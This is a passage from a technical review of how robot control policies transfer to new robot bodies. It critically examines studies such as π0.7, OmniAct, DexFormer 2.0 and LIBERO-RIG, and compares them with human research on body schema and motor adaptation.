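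The near-tie is less precise than it looks. Thirty attempts can give 80.0% or 83.3% but not 80.6%, so the published figure must rest on some other count or average. With so few attempts, the operators' true rate could also be anywhere from about 61% to 92%. These were also their first attempts, and they would presumably have improved with an hour's practice. The comparison therefore shows that π0.7 handled the unfamiliar combination about as well as an expert who was new to it, not that it folds as well as a person can with that robot.

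The same paper contains a useful series of easier transfers, in which two earlier models from the company, π0.5 and π0.6, dropped out as the robots grew less alike:

- Several kinds of robot had supplied data for setting a table, and all three models did well on a two-armed robot that had not.
- Only the large UR5e pair had supplied data for packing a bag into a backpack and for nesting plastic containers. On the smaller two-armed robot π0.5 did very badly, while π0.6 and π0.7 still did well.
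- Only the small two-armed robot had supplied data for putting shirts into a paper bag. On a single UR5e arm, π0.7 did much better than both earlier models.

The task and the number of robots that supplied data changed at every step along with the robots themselves, so these results don't show how much of the decline in performance came from differences between the bodies.

On the less similar robots, π0.7 also changed its method. Operators of the small robot had used one arm to hold the paper bag open and the other to insert the shirt. π0.7 had the single UR5e, which stands taller, lower the shirt into the bag from above. When folding, operators of the light arms tilted the gripper to press the cloth against the table, whereas π0.7 had the UR5e grasp it vertically, which suits that arm's geometry better.

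Ai and colleagues regard these as strategies that the model discovered. The model may instead have carried over grasps from the UR5e's other tasks, and the experiment can't rule this out. π0.7 also had help from a second model, which uses the robot's current camera images to generate pictures of how the scene should look at the end of the next step. For folding with the UR5e, those pictures show plausible grasps for that robot, and they improved the results significantly. Even so, the paper puts success on new combinations of robot and task at 60% to 80%, compared with over 90% for many familiar tasks.

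### Hands and a soft arm

The trials so far involve two-jaw grippers, or a hand used like one. With multi-fingered hands, the commands for one hand no longer match those for another, because one may have 12 joints and another 16, with fingers of different lengths. *Cross-Hand Latent Representation for Vision-Language-Action Models* (Jiang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) deals with this by giving four robot hands a shared code. Each hand has its own small encoder, which turns joint angles into a list of numbers, and its own decoder, which turns such a list back into joint angles.

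The encoders and decoders learn from random hand poses, without demonstrations. Training mainly rewards them for reproducing a pose after it passes through a hand's encoder and decoder, and for making the same code produce a similar pinch on every hand, with the thumb at about the same distance and direction from each finger. A VLA called XL-VLA then learns to predict codes instead of joint angles.

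The researchers recorded 50 demonstrations of each of ten tasks on each hand, and compared XL-VLA with π0, an older relative of π0.5, trained on the same data with ordinary joint commands. Across ten trials per task and hand, mean success was 72% with the shared code and 32% without it. The gain varied a lot between tasks. Success rose from 8% to 55% for sorting cans, but only from 25% to 35% for pushing two sugar boxes together.

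All four hands were in the training data, so the main comparison concerns learning from several bodies at once. To test transfer, Jiang and colleagues held out some combinations of hand and task, so this was again a test of new tasks on known bodies. XL-VLA did at least as well as the baseline on every held-out combination. But the baseline was a π0 trained on a single hand, with software converting its movements for the other hands, so it had learned from less varied data and also lacked the shared code. In principle, a fifth hand would need only its own encoder and decoder, but these trials don't include one.

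Another of their experiments tests the code without the policy. They took movements recorded on two of the hands, converted them through the code and replayed them on the other two. A replay counted as a success if the hand neither lost contact with the object nor collided with itself. Replays succeeded 81% to 82% of the time, so almost one in five failed. An earlier method succeeded 60% to 61% of the time.

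The largest change of body is in *Bridging Embodiment Gaps* (Su, Meo and colleagues, 2025), which ran two VLAs on a soft arm. The arm is about a metre tall and weighs five kilograms. Each of its three sections has an ordinary joint followed by a flexible segment that tendons bend, by up to 80 degrees in the first section and 50 in the other two. The soft arm is a different type of body from the UR5 used for comparison, but it had the same gripper and camera arrangement.

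Without tuning, both models failed. The policies commanded movements that a rigid arm could make but the soft arm could not, so its segments reached their bending limits and it kept getting stuck partway. Using commands in gripper coordinates did not prevent this problem of unreachable targets, described in the previous section. The untuned policies ran only on the soft arm, so some of the failure may have come from the new laboratory and tasks.

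After tuning on demonstrations from the soft arm, one of the models, OpenVLA-OFT, matched its own UR5 success rate on two tasks that involved putting food on a plate. In a third task, the soft arm fed a marshmallow to a person. π0 also did well after tuning, though slightly less so on two of the three tasks. Each task had only ten trials, so equal success rates are weak evidence of equal ability. The study does show that a policy that is useless on a very different arm may need only a small dataset to become useful. *World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies* reports a similar result for more ordinary robots. Its model adapted to a new robot with 30 minutes of data and could still attempt tasks that were not in that data.

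### Joint commands or gripper poses?

Researchers disagree about whether gripper poses or joint commands transfer better to new bodies. On geometric grounds, gripper poses should have the advantage, but Ai and colleagues found no substantial difference when they compared the two in their earlier models across a range of transfer tasks. They then used joint commands for π0.7.

I would expect that result for robots already in the training data. A model trained on examples of a UR5e packing bags could have learned where a given set of joint angles puts the gripper, so calculating the position in software adds little. The model has no such examples for an arm it has never controlled, so the geometry has to come from another source.

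In the other two trials, software supplied the geometric information that the policy lacked. Piseno and colleagues kept a policy that issues joint commands, but converted those commands through the fingertips into gripper poses before sending them to a new arm. Yi and colleagues used gripper poses from the start, and performance barely dropped after the swap.

Gripper poses alone are not enough, as Zha and colleagues stress. Their best evidence is that the matched policies, which shared LAP-3B's architecture and data, succeeded only half as often. A pose is also no use to an arm that can't reach it, as the soft arm shows. The results with hands suggest that raw joint commands can hurt performance even on bodies seen in training, when those bodies differ a lot and each supplies only 50 demonstrations per task. However, Jiang and colleagues compared joint angles with a learned code, not with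 fingertip positions.

None of these trials ran one policy with both kinds of command on an unseen arm, a comparison that would settle which works better there. For now, the evidence favors gripper poses with a correct converter for an arm outside the training data. The choice seems to matter much less for a known arm.

### Demonstrations from a company

In October 2026 the start-up Dream Labs released Dream-1, a model that customers use over the internet. According to Dream Labs' *Zero-Shot to New Robots* (2026), it can control many two-armed robots with two-jaw grippers without any data from them. This is the broadest claim about unseen robots, and it has the least measurement behind it. If it is true, Dream-1 works on far more unseen robots than any trial above included, though they are of a familiar type.

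The evidence is video. The company shows clips of 27 simulated robots, with up to five "picked" rollouts each, and 21 clips of real robots, including a PR2, a research robot that first appeared 18 years ago. Outside testers in places such as Paris, Seoul and Shenzhen contributed other clips, in which robots stack cups, pull out a tissue or fold a box. The company plays the clips at three to eight times real speed. It captions one group as tasks that Dream-1 was able to do, so that group excludes failures.

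The clips come without success rates. They show that the model can sometimes complete a task on a robot it has no data from, and the variety of sites makes it less likely that the results depend on one carefully prepared laboratory. But a policy that succeeds nine times in ten and one that succeeds once in twenty could both produce such a set of clips. Dream Labs itself describes "early signs" of generalisation to new bodies.

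### What a few dozen trials leave out

Even the careful studies are small. Zha and colleagues gave each policy 40 trials per robot, Piseno and colleagues 48, and Su and colleagues ten per task. Samples of this size can distinguish a rate of 52% from zero, but they are much less useful for measuring rare events. If a robot gets through 120 trials without a dangerous movement, the true rate could still be as high as one in 40. At that rate, a robot that performs 100 tasks a day would make two or three dangerous movements daily.

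The tasks are also undemanding. Most involve moving a light object across a table at moderate speed, where a miss has no consequences and the robot can often try again. Folding shirts and hanging cups on pegs require more precision, but Zha and colleagues say they have not tried LAP-3B on tasks that need fast reactions or extreme accuracy. The calculations for moving targets and hard contact suggest that a change of body would do more harm on such tasks.

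Piseno and colleagues stopped a trial after 60 seconds, or earlier if the robot was about to damage its gripper or hand. Any laboratory would do the same, but the most worrying movements therefore end before anyone can see their consequences. The published scores don't distinguish trials that someone had to stop from other incomplete trials. Apart from the replays with robot hands, which counted self-collisions, the main results of these studies are rates of success or progress and don't include forces, speeds or near misses.

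The small number of bodies is the hardest limitation of real-robot trials to overcome. The developers of LAP-3B and Cloak tested them on a total of six new combinations of arm and gripper, two of which used a YAM arm. Trials on three or four robots can show that transfer is possible, but not how performance depends on link length, joint count or gripper shape, because those features all change together from one robot to the next. Varying them one at a time on real hardware would require building a robot for every value.

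## Simulation experiments with many generated bodies

In a simulator, a robot's body is a text file that lists its links, joints and motors, with their dimensions, masses and limits. Lengthening a forearm means editing one number, and a program can generate hundreds of thousands of these files. Existing robot datasets typically contain around a hundred bodies, according to *Intelligence Across Embodiments* (2026), and simulation could raise that number by orders of magnitude. Simulation is the only practical way to vary the body thousands of times, but the results depend on how well the simulator reproduces motors, friction and contact, and on which bodies the program generates.

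### Generating arms that can pick things up

Most randomly generated arms are useless. *OmniAct*, which trained one policy on about 800,000 generated arms, used this process:

1. A random seed fixes everything about a candidate arm, including its joints and their limits, the shape and mass of its links, its motors and its appearance. About a quarter of the finished arms combine links from two different robots.
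2. Software rejects arms whose parts collide with each other, which removes 84.4% of the candidates.
3. For the rest, it checks by inverse kinematics whether the arm can reach typical grasps on randomly chosen objects. This removes another 97.5%, leaving about four in every thousand of the original candidates.
4. A planner attempts two tasks with each remaining arm in randomly generated scenes. Only the successful attempts, about 35%, become training data.

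The result was just over a million recordings, averaging about ten seconds. The middle 90% of the arms have a reach of 0.86 to 1.74 metres and weigh 3.9 to 18.3 kg.

The filter also passes candidate arms with eight joints about 40 times as often as those with six (0.653% versus 0.016%). The YAM and UR3 arms in the trials described earlier both have six joints.

### Joints in camera coordinates

With every image, OmniAct receives a description of the robot that gives each joint's position and axis direction relative to the camera. For example, an elbow might be 80 cm in front of the camera and 20 cm to the left, turning about a vertical axis. Software calculates these values from the joint readings, the robot's description file and the camera's calibrated position. With three cameras, each joint has three sets of coordinates, and the network can match each set to the image from the same camera.

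The network has 12 slots for joints and other marked points, such as fingertips. A short arm leaves the first slots empty, so the gripper always occupies the last ones. The network predicts a change in each joint's position and a change in the gripper's pose, and both predictions contribute to the robot's movement.

In 2,000 simulated episodes where both the arm and the scene were new, OmniAct succeeded 63.0% of the time, compared with 17.8% for π0.5 and 57.9% for the best of the other policies. The table breaks these averages down for some of the tasks and includes π0.5's results on a simulated Franka, the robot this version of π0.5 was tuned for.

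| Task | π0.5, simulated Franka | π0.5, new arms | Best other policy, new arms | OmniAct, new arms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up an object | 29.5% | 1.9% | 65.4% | 70.4% |
| Pick and place | 17.2% | 5.1% | 48.7% | 59.6% |
| Open something | 43.1% | 23.6% | 60.6% | 60.9% |
| Close something | 73.4% | 69.2% | 68.9% | 71.8% |
| All six task types | 28.2% | 17.8% | 57.9% | 63.0% |

The gap between 63.0% and 17.8% overstates the effect of a new body, because π0.5 completed only 28.2% of the simulated tasks even on its own robot. Still, the new arms nearly eliminated its success at picking things up. They hardly affected closing, perhaps because an arm can push a door shut without a precise grasp. The Franka episodes used different scenes, so the comparison is only approximate.

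The 57.9% result is more informative because it isolates the effect of the joint description. It comes from a version of UMI, a method designed for demonstrations with handheld grippers, that the researchers trained on OmniAct's own data with all three cameras. This version lacked only the description, which therefore added about five points on average. Most of the success came from the varied training data. The cameras had a much larger effect than the description, since UMI succeeded only 21.1% of the time with the wrist view alone.

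The researchers also tested GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose model, on three of the task types. It succeeded in 41.1% of episodes, compared with 64.7% for OmniAct. With twice as many steps, it succeeded in 54.8%.

### An arm at the edge of the training range

The researchers then ran the policies on two real arms, with 20 attempts each at moving an object to a target. One was a Franka, which had supplied no training data for OmniAct but closely resembles some of the generated arms. The other was an OpenYAM, whose reach of 0.76 metres is shorter than that of almost 99% of the training arms. Its joints are also unusually soft, and it carried a fine-tipped gripper that none of the policies had trained on.

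| Policy | Franka | OpenYAM |
|---|---|---|
| OmniAct | 14 of 20 | 13 of 20 |
| UMI with all cameras, trained on OmniAct's data | 11 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| MolmoAct2, using the version made for each robot | 14 of 20 | 7 of 20 |
| LAP-3B | 8 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| DreamZero | 15 of 20 | failed or unsafe every time |
| π0.5 | 13 of 20 | failed or unsafe every time |
| MolmoBot | 8 of 20 | failed or unsafe every time |

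A five-point difference in simulation became 13 successes versus none on the real OpenYAM. UMI's simulated score of 57.9% was close to its 55% on the real Franka, but it did not predict UMI's failure on the OpenYAM. The simulated test arms came from the same generator as the training arms, so the average score mostly reflects performance on typical arms.

*OmniAct* concludes that training on many bodies is enough for arms that resemble them, while a description of the joints helps at the edge of the range. The results fit that conclusion, but they come from one unusual arm. UMI could have failed because of the arm's short reach, soft joints or gripper, or because of some difference between the simulator and reality that matters more on this arm. Zero successes in 20 attempts is also compatible with a true success rate of up to about 14%.

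LAP-3B's success on another laboratory's YAM did not carry over to this one. Its developers had reported success on three new robots, including a YAM, and *OmniAct* gives its success rate on that YAM as 30%. A policy with that rate would fail 20 trials in a row less than once in a thousand times, so chance is not a plausible explanation. The cause is unclear, but the gripper was different, and some objects were at the limit of the arm's reach. The camera mounts and software settings may also have differed. OmniAct's developers, who ran the comparison, probably had less practice with LAP-3B than its own developers did.

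The three policies in the bottom rows all have the same mark, which means that the policy did not support the robot and either failed or behaved "completely unsafely" on every attempt. The table therefore can't be used to count dangerous movements. π0.5 may have had trouble partly because it lacked a converter like the one Piseno and colleagues used to run it on a YAM.

OmniAct also adapted its grasp to the object and the arm. On the OpenYAM, it picked up a cube from above but turned its wrist to take a knife from the side. On the Lite6, an arm with a short reach, it approached a distant object from the side, with the gripper tilted only about 20° from the table, although the OpenYAM could reach down from above to an object at the same distance. The planner that produced the training data allowed grasps from many directions, so the policy may have learned this flexibility from its examples.

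### More bodies or more data

Halving the number of training arms lowered OmniAct's simulated success rate by 6.5 points, and using only an eighth of them lowered it by 26.8 points, to 36.2%. Each arm contributed only about 1.3 recordings, so removing seven-eighths of the arms also removed about seven-eighths of the demonstrations. The experiment therefore can't show how much of the drop came from less variety in bodies and how much from fewer demonstrations.

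*Towards Embodiment Scaling Laws in Robot Locomotion* (2025) did separate them, for walking robots on flat ground. The researchers generated 1,012 robots: 348 humanoids, 332 with four legs and 332 with six. They varied thigh and calf lengths from 0.4 to 1.6 times a standard value, gave each leg between zero and three knees, and limited how far some knees could bend. For each training robot, they trained a specialist controller by reinforcement learning, in which a policy improves by trial and error to earn a numerical reward. A single network then learned to imitate the specialists, using a description of each robot's joints. Training the specialists alone took about five days on 160 graphics processors.

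The researchers kept a fifth of the robots for testing. Training on more bodies raised the reward on those test robots, in some cases doubling it. The reward combines following speed commands with penalties for things like jerky motion, so doubling it does not mean that a robot falls half as often. For robots with four or six legs, the reward levelled off at around 100 training bodies, while for humanoids it was still rising at about 280, the most available. The researchers then trained on only 5% of the bodies, with more recordings of each. Four times as much data brought some improvement, but further data brought almost none. So for walking, a wider variety of bodies brought gains that more data on the same bodies could not.

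The kind of variety among the training robots also matters. *H-Zero* found that training on more humanoids improved performance on unseen ones, especially when the training robots differed in structure. Randomising one robot's physical parameters produced movements that were not much like those of other robots.

### New pairings of arms and hands

*DexFormer 2.0* (2026) provides similar evidence for grasping, with far fewer bodies. It combined four robot arms with six multi-fingered hands into 24 pairs. It trained a single policy on 18 pairs by reinforcement learning, giving the policy a description of every joint, and held out the other six. Each arm and hand in the held-out pairs also appeared in training, so only the combinations were new.

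The policy had to lift an object and hold it within five centimetres of a target position for the last half-second. It succeeded in 89% of episodes on the training pairs and 51% on the held-out pairs. With ten household objects it had never trained on, the rates were 89% and 49%. New combinations of familiar parts therefore lowered success by about 38 points, while new objects barely changed it, though these were simple objects such as fruit and cans.

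The researchers also repeated the training with fewer pairs while keeping the total amount of practice the same, so each pair got more of it:

| Training pairs | Success on training pairs | Success on the same six held-out pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 56.58% | 0.07% |
| 12 | 61.07% | 5.65% |
| 18 | 89.01% | 51.18% |

Every training set included all four arms and all six hands. With only six pairs, each hand appeared on just one arm, so nothing in training would reward the policy for learning what a hand does independently of its arm. With 18 pairs, every hand appeared on three of the four arms. It seems plausible that the policy then had to learn about hands and arms separately, which is what a new pairing requires.

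The jump between 12 and 18 pairs is hard to interpret, however, because success on the training pairs also rose sharply. The final policy may simply have learned to grasp better. The training pairs also differ from row to row, so the column for training success is less comparable across rows than the last column.

Entirely new hands were harder. Mean success across four of them was 17%, and individual combinations ranged from 4.6% to 41.2%. Damaging a known hand, by holding one finger joint's command at zero from the start, lowered success on the held-out pairs from 51% to 46%. Losing the use of one joint reduced this policy's success much less than moving a hand to another arm did.

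In trials with a real Flexiv arm, a hand from a training pair put the object in a basket in 23 of 25 attempts, and a hand from a held-out pair did so in 17 of 25. The robot ran student policies, which were trained in simulation to imitate the original policy using depth-camera images. The second pair was held out from the original policy's training, so these trials are weaker evidence about new bodies if the student had practised with that hand in simulation.

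### Working out the body from recent movement

DexFormer 2.0 keeps a memory of its last 16 steps, about a quarter of a second. Removing this memory cut success from 51% to 24% on held-out pairs, but only from 89% to 79% on training pairs. A joint description contains limits and positions but not, for example, how quickly a particular finger follows a command under load. The policy can infer that by comparing its recent commands with what happened next. It may already have learned such details for the bodies it trained on, which would explain why the memory mattered less there.

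Memory also helps with an object that is slipping or rolling, so some of the benefit must have another source. An earlier version, DexFormer 1.0, which had a memory but no description of the joints, succeeded on only 14% of episodes with held-out pairs. Removing the information about which joints are close together in the robot's structure hurt performance as much as removing the memory. For grasping, the policy needed both a description and recent experience.

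With enough experience in a new body, a policy for walking robots apparently doesn't need a description of that body. Liu, Pathak and Agarwal (2025), in *LocoFormer*, trained a policy on randomly generated robots with legs or wheels and gave it no description of their bodies. Its memory covers up to 18 seconds and can include earlier falls. In simulated tests on ten robots that were not in the training data, the policy covered 96% of the distance to its goal on average. A policy with a description but a much shorter memory covered 78%. On the TRON1, a two-legged robot without ankles, LocoFormer covered 87% and the other policy 7%. Five seconds of practice raised LocoFormer's score to 96%.

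Liu and colleagues' results show that a policy can infer a lot about its body by moving it. They don't show that a description of the body is useless, because Liu and colleagues did not report a policy with both a long memory and a description. On real robots, LocoFormer also kept walking when someone locked a knee or attached stilts. But it takes a few seconds to adapt to a new body, and it sometimes falls before it does. Falls are harmless in a simulator, but a robot arm working next to a person could injure them with a bad movement before it adapts.

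### One controller for seven humanoids

In *Scalable and General Whole-Body Control for Cross-Humanoid Locomotion*, Xue, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained a walking controller on humanoids with 12 to 32 working joints, all variations of a single template. They mainly wanted to avoid physically impossible bodies. If a program changes a link's mass and inertia independently, it can produce a link that is harder to spin about one axis than about the other two combined, which is impossible for any solid object.

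They avoid this with some algebra. A link's mass, centre of mass and inertia fit into a four-by-four matrix J, which must be positive definite for a physically possible link. Any such matrix can be written as J = LLᵀ, where L is triangular. The program multiplies L by another invertible matrix U, which gives

J′ = (UL)(UL)ᵀ

This matrix is positive definite for any choice of U, so the new link is always physically possible. When the researchers instead approximated the links as simple boxes, the same type of network worked well only on a few robots with similar mass distributions.

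In simulation, the controller kept all 12 test humanoids upright and earned about 85% of the reward of specialist controllers trained for each robot. Without further training, it then ran on seven real humanoids, including two versions of the Unitree G1, and Xue and colleagues report that it completed every task.

The researchers commanded each robot to walk forward at 0.6 metres a second for ten seconds. The average speed error was 27% to 108% larger in reality than in simulation. The worst case was the Dobot Atom, whose average error of 0.131 metres a second would put it about 1.3 metres from where it should be after the six-metre walk.

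### Why walking transfers more readily

Some of walking's apparent advantage over grasping comes from how researchers score the two tasks. A humanoid can miss its intended position by more than a metre and still count as walking well, while a gripper that misses a cup by three centimetres has failed.

The inputs are also simpler. The controllers of Xue and colleagues and of *Towards Embodiment Scaling Laws in Robot Locomotion* use joint readings and the motion of the robot's trunk, without cameras, so they can't be affected by the unfamiliar look of a gripper, which caused much trouble for the arms in real trials. A command to walk forward at a given speed also means the same thing on every robot, and Xue and colleagues acknowledge that their method depends on this.

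Walking is also easier to train than manipulation. *Sumo* (2026) notes that rewards for walking have become fairly standard and that developers can make the terrain harder in a controlled way, whereas the variety of situations in manipulation is difficult to cover in advance. Objects are a large part of that variety, since they differ endlessly in shape, mass and texture, as *Sim-to-Real Reinforcement Learning for Vision-Based Dexterous Manipulation on Humanoids* (2025) points out. *Closing the Reality Gap* (2026) attributes the slow progress of simulation-trained robot hands to the limits of touch sensors and motor models.

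These are mostly differences between tasks, not between arms and legs. The 2024 survey *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* found that reinforcement learning had succeeded more in narrow manipulation tasks, such as grasping and assembly, than in open-ended ones. DexFormer 2.0 fits that pattern, since it uses a single task and simple objects.

Walking does not always transfer well either. In *Multi-Embodiment Locomotion at Scale with extreme Embodiment Randomization*, Bohlinger and Peters (2025) trained a policy on 49 robots at a time, with up to ten million variations of them, and tested it on the one left out. The policy controlled two real four-legged robots very well. The Booster T1, a humanoid, walked forwards and sideways but regularly fell when it turned or walked backwards. The policy was too unstable to transfer to the Unitree H1 until the researchers added that robot to the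 training set.

*Towards Embodiment Scaling Laws in Robot Locomotion* got an H1 to walk without training on it, although less well than a four-legged Go2. But the standard dimensions for its generated robots were partly based on the H1 and Go2. The generated humanoid closest to the H1 differed from it by a few centimetres at each joint and about ten centimetres in height. The H1 was new to the policy but close to the middle of its training range, unlike the OpenYAM in the OmniAct trials. A thousand bodies can therefore be enough if some of them resemble the target robot, but even ten million may not include any that do.

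### Failures on the same robot

Manipulation policies can also fail without any change of robot. *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested this on LIBERO, a set of simulated tabletop tasks on which many policies succeed more than 90% of the time. One test changed only the arm's starting pose, keeping the same links, cameras and controller. Success fell from 97.1% to 37.2% for the OpenVLA-OFT policy and from 94.2% to 6.6% for π0.

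Later policies do better but still have the problem. *IndustrialVLA-Bench* (2026) tested six models on the same kinds of change and found average success rates of 60% with the robot altered and 58% with the camera moved. It calls the first a change of "robot appearance or embodiment", but in LIBERO-Plus it is a change to the arm's starting pose, so a reader could easily mistake the 60% for evidence about transfer to new bodies.

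In *LIBERO-RIG*, Cui, Wang and colleagues (2026) kept the same simulated Franka arm and changed its setup in 11 ways, such as moving the camera, shifting the base or altering the control rate. The average success rate of eight policies fell from 93% to 77% with moderate changes and to 51% with the largest ones. Moving the external camera reduced success the most, to 45% even at the moderate level. If a policy fails on a new arm and the camera has also moved, the camera may be the main cause. Testing the policy on the old arm with the camera moved by the same amount would help show which change caused the failure.

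According to the earlier derivation, a simple controller that corrects by sight should tolerate axes that are 30° off with only a slight delay. The learned policies in the benchmark were much more sensitive. When Cui and colleagues rotated the command frame by 2° to 25°, OpenVLA-OFT's average success fell from 97% to 67%. Making commands up to 50% too strong or too weak reduced success only to 91%.

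One policy, X-VLA, was barely affected by either fault. It outputs the position the gripper should reach instead of the next small movement. Cui and colleagues suggest this lets the robot keep correcting the remaining error. The advantage would disappear if the miscalibration also put the target in the wrong place.

A version of OpenVLA-OFT trained on more varied images succeeded 79% of the time when the external camera moved, compared with 59% for the original. It did no better than the original when the command frame was rotated, because that fault leaves the camera images unchanged.

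## How people and animals adjust to a changed body

The policies in those benchmarks repeat the same mistake on every attempt because their networks do not learn while running. When an experimenter shifts a person's view or pushes on their arm, the person makes large errors at first but much smaller ones within minutes. Researchers explain this recovery partly by the body schema, the nervous system's representation of the body that it uses to guide movement. They have studied the schema for over a century, in patients who have lost part of it and in volunteers whose view, arm or tool was altered.

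### Body schema and body image

Psychologists distinguish the body schema from the body image, which covers what people perceive, believe and feel about their bodies. People rely on the schema to drink from a cup in the dark, and on the image to judge from a mirror whether they have gained weight.

The main evidence that body schema and body image are separate representations comes from a few patients described in *Body schema and body image as internal representations of the body* (Vallar, 2024). After damage to the parietal lobe, R.S. had trouble detecting touches but could still locate them better than chance. G.L., whose large sensory nerve fibres no longer worked, could feel something cold on the skin but could not point to the spot when blindfolded. G.L. could still name the location of a touch or show it on a picture of a body. The physiologist Jacques Paillard concluded that R.S.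 had a damaged body image and G.L. a damaged body schema.

Ian Waterman (I.W. in the literature) lost all sense of touch and proprioception (awareness of limb position) below the neck. He controls his movements by watching his limbs and thinking about each posture, so his conscious body image seems to have partly replaced the missing body schema. *Body models in humans, animals, and robots* (Hoffmann, 2020) compares robots to Waterman because they too rely on an explicit description of the body.

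Researchers disagree about whether the body schema and the body image are clearly separate. In *Body schema and body image*, de Vignemont (2009) points out that researchers distinguish them by three criteria: whether a representation is conscious, how long it lasts, and whether it serves action or perception. As a result, some researchers call the image holistic and the schema not, while others claim the reverse. The image can seem to be whatever is left once the schema is defined. Vallar calls the boundary fuzzy and reports a proposal to drop both terms. De Vignemont would keep the concept of a schema, because the rival classifications agree that some representation of the body guides action.

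*Somatosensory Loss Influences the Adoption of Self-Centered Versus Decentered Perspectives* reports that two people with similar losses of body sensation used very different strategies on the same task. Still, the cases suggest that moving a body and describing it are at least partly separate abilities. A vision-language-action model may likewise misjudge a reach even when it outputs the correct length of its arm.

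### Throwing through prisms

Prism goggles shift everything the wearer sees to one side. In *Limited Plasticity of Prismatic Visuomotor Adaptation*, Spang, Wischhusen and Fahle (2017) asked 40 volunteers to throw soft balls at a spot on a wall two metres away, through prisms that shifted the view by about 16°. The first throw missed by an average of 14.0° when the prisms shifted the view to the right and 12.7° when they shifted it to the left, roughly half a metre at the wall in either case. The balls stuck where they landed, so people could see how far off they were, and their errors shrank quickly.

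When the goggles came off, the first throw missed by 10° to 11° in the opposite direction. This after-effect helps to distinguish adaptation from a deliberate strategy, because someone who had merely decided to aim to one side could stop once the goggles were off.

The adjustment was never quite complete. Throws still missed by about 1° after 120 attempts and by 0.6°, or about two centimetres at the wall, after 240. Spang and colleagues suggest that people are limited in how well they can evaluate errors when their movements vary. Throws without prisms scattered by 2.2°, so a bias of 0.6° would be hard to notice. A robot that learns from its own errors may likewise retain a bias smaller than its normal scatter, which could matter in precise assembly.

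The ability to adjust is also separate from the ability to move well. In *Throwing while looking through prisms. I. Focal olivocerebellar lesions impair adaptation*, Martin, Thach and colleagues (1996) tested patients with damage to the cerebellum, which helps coordinate movement, or to its connections. Patients with damage in the area supplied by one artery usually adapted poorly or not at all, though they had little or no trouble with coordination. Those with damage in another artery's area usually moved clumsily but could still adapt. Smooth movement on a familiar robot is therefore weak evidence that a policy can adjust to a new robot.

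### Reaching against an artificial force

Shadmehr and Mussa-Ivaldi (1994), in *Adaptive Representation of Dynamics during Learning of a Motor Task*, changed the forces on the arm instead of the view. Eight people held the handle of a small robot and moved it to targets 10 cm away. The robot could push on the hand with a force that depended on the hand's speed and direction. The force was about 15 newtons for each metre per second of hand speed, or roughly 6 newtons at the peak of a half-second reach. It was zero when the hand was still, so people could not feel it before they moved.

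At first their hands veered off course, slowed, and hooked back towards the target. They then made 1,000 reaches, and the researchers left the force off in about one in ten. With practice, all eight people's movements came to resemble their normal, nearly straight reaches, and many said they no longer felt the force. But in the reaches without the force, their hands veered the other way, and this after-effect grew with practice.

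A simplified version of the paper's model explains the reversal. Let E be the joint torque needed to cancel the robot's push, and Ê the torque that the nervous system adds in anticipation. The unbalanced torque on the arm is then

Ê − E

1. At first exposure, Ê is zero, so an unbalanced torque of −E drives the hand off course.
2. After practice, Ê is close to E and the path is nearly straight.
3. When the motors stop, E is zero, and the remaining torque Ê drives the hand off course in the opposite direction.

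The muscles also act like springs and dampers that pull the arm towards its planned path, which explains the hooks. A simulation with these components reproduced the original errors and the after-effects.

Moullet, Roby-Brami and Guigon (2022), in *What is the nature of motor adaptation to dynamic perturbations?*, dispute part of this account. In their experiment, the mirror image was absent or much weaker than such models predict. They think people may instead learn to aim at shifted targets, which would also change their commands.

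Prediction error, the difference between the expected and the sensed result of a movement, is the most likely driver of this learning. Participants weren't told to move in a straight line, and even their first reaches ended near the target, so missing the target can't fully explain why their paths straightened. Saving effort may have contributed. *Visual Feedback Is Not Necessary for the Learning of Novel Dynamics* found that people adapted without seeing their movements, even to a force that magnified any sideways deviation. The closest equivalent in a robot is the prediction residual, which joint sensors can supply when the camera images look normal.

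After-effects also show that adjusting to one body can cause errors on return to the old one. A robot that has adapted to a heavy tool may lift its arm too forcefully just after someone removes the tool. A reliable cue may prevent this. In Crevecoeur, Mathew and Lefèvre's *Separability of Human Motor Memories during reaching adaptation with force cues* (2022), adults learned two opposite force fields when a background load on the arm signalled which one to expect. A correct label for the attached tool could serve as such a cue for a robot.

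### Did the body change, or the world?

A thrower cannot tell from a miss alone what caused it. A ball may land too far to the right because the goggles shifted the view, because the thrower's arm is tired, or because of a gust of wind. The first two call for a correction on the next throw, but the same correction after a gust would make the next throw worse.

Whether an error persists can help identify its cause, but people do not wait long to find out. When an experimenter randomly changes the properties of an object between attempts to lift it, people base their grip on a weighted average of about the last three attempts, with the most recent counting most. They therefore adjust even to changes that don't help predict the next attempt.

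Even when the error is consistent, it can be hard to know which part of the body to correct. In the nineteenth century, Hermann von Helmholtz adapted to prisms using only his right hand and found that his left hand had adapted too. He concluded that his sense of where his eyes were pointing had changed, since a change in the felt position of his right hand would not have helped his left. But Spang and colleagues cite more recent experiments in which adaptation did not transfer between pointing and throwing, or even between fingers of the same hand, which suggests that corrections can be narrower than the one Helmholtz proposed.

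Shadmehr and Mussa-Ivaldi tested how learning about the force transferred to a new arm posture. People practised reaching on their right, then reached on their left, with the shoulder and elbow at different angles. They might expect either the same forces on the hand or the same torques at the joints. These two predictions were almost identical on the right but nearly unrelated on the left, because the arm's Jacobian depends on its posture. The after-effects on the left fitted the torque prediction better. People behaved as if the arm itself had changed, though the force came from a machine. Other experiments, including one on catching, favour external coordinates, so the result may depend on the task.

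Robots face the same ambiguity. If an object slips in the gripper and the software attributes the error to the arm, it may change a self-model that was already accurate.

### A longer arm and a displaced hand

Tools change the effective length of the arm without changing the arm. In *Tool-use induces morphological updating of the body schema*, Cardinali, Frassinetti and colleagues had people pick up an object with a 40 cm mechanical grabber and then with their bare hand. After people used the grabber, their bare-hand reaches were slower, with lower peak speed and acceleration, but their grasp did not change. Pointing also slowed, although nobody had practised it with the tool. A wrist weight as heavy as the grabber did not have this effect, so tiredness from the extra load probably doesn't explain the slowing.

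In another of their experiments, 12 blindfolded people pointed to where they felt touches on the arm that had used the tool. The distance they indicated between elbow and fingertip increased, as though the arm had grown. The changes in movement lasted at least 10 to 15 minutes and did not make grasps less accurate. These results are consistent with research on macaques, whose neural representation of the space around the hand extends to include a tool after they use it.

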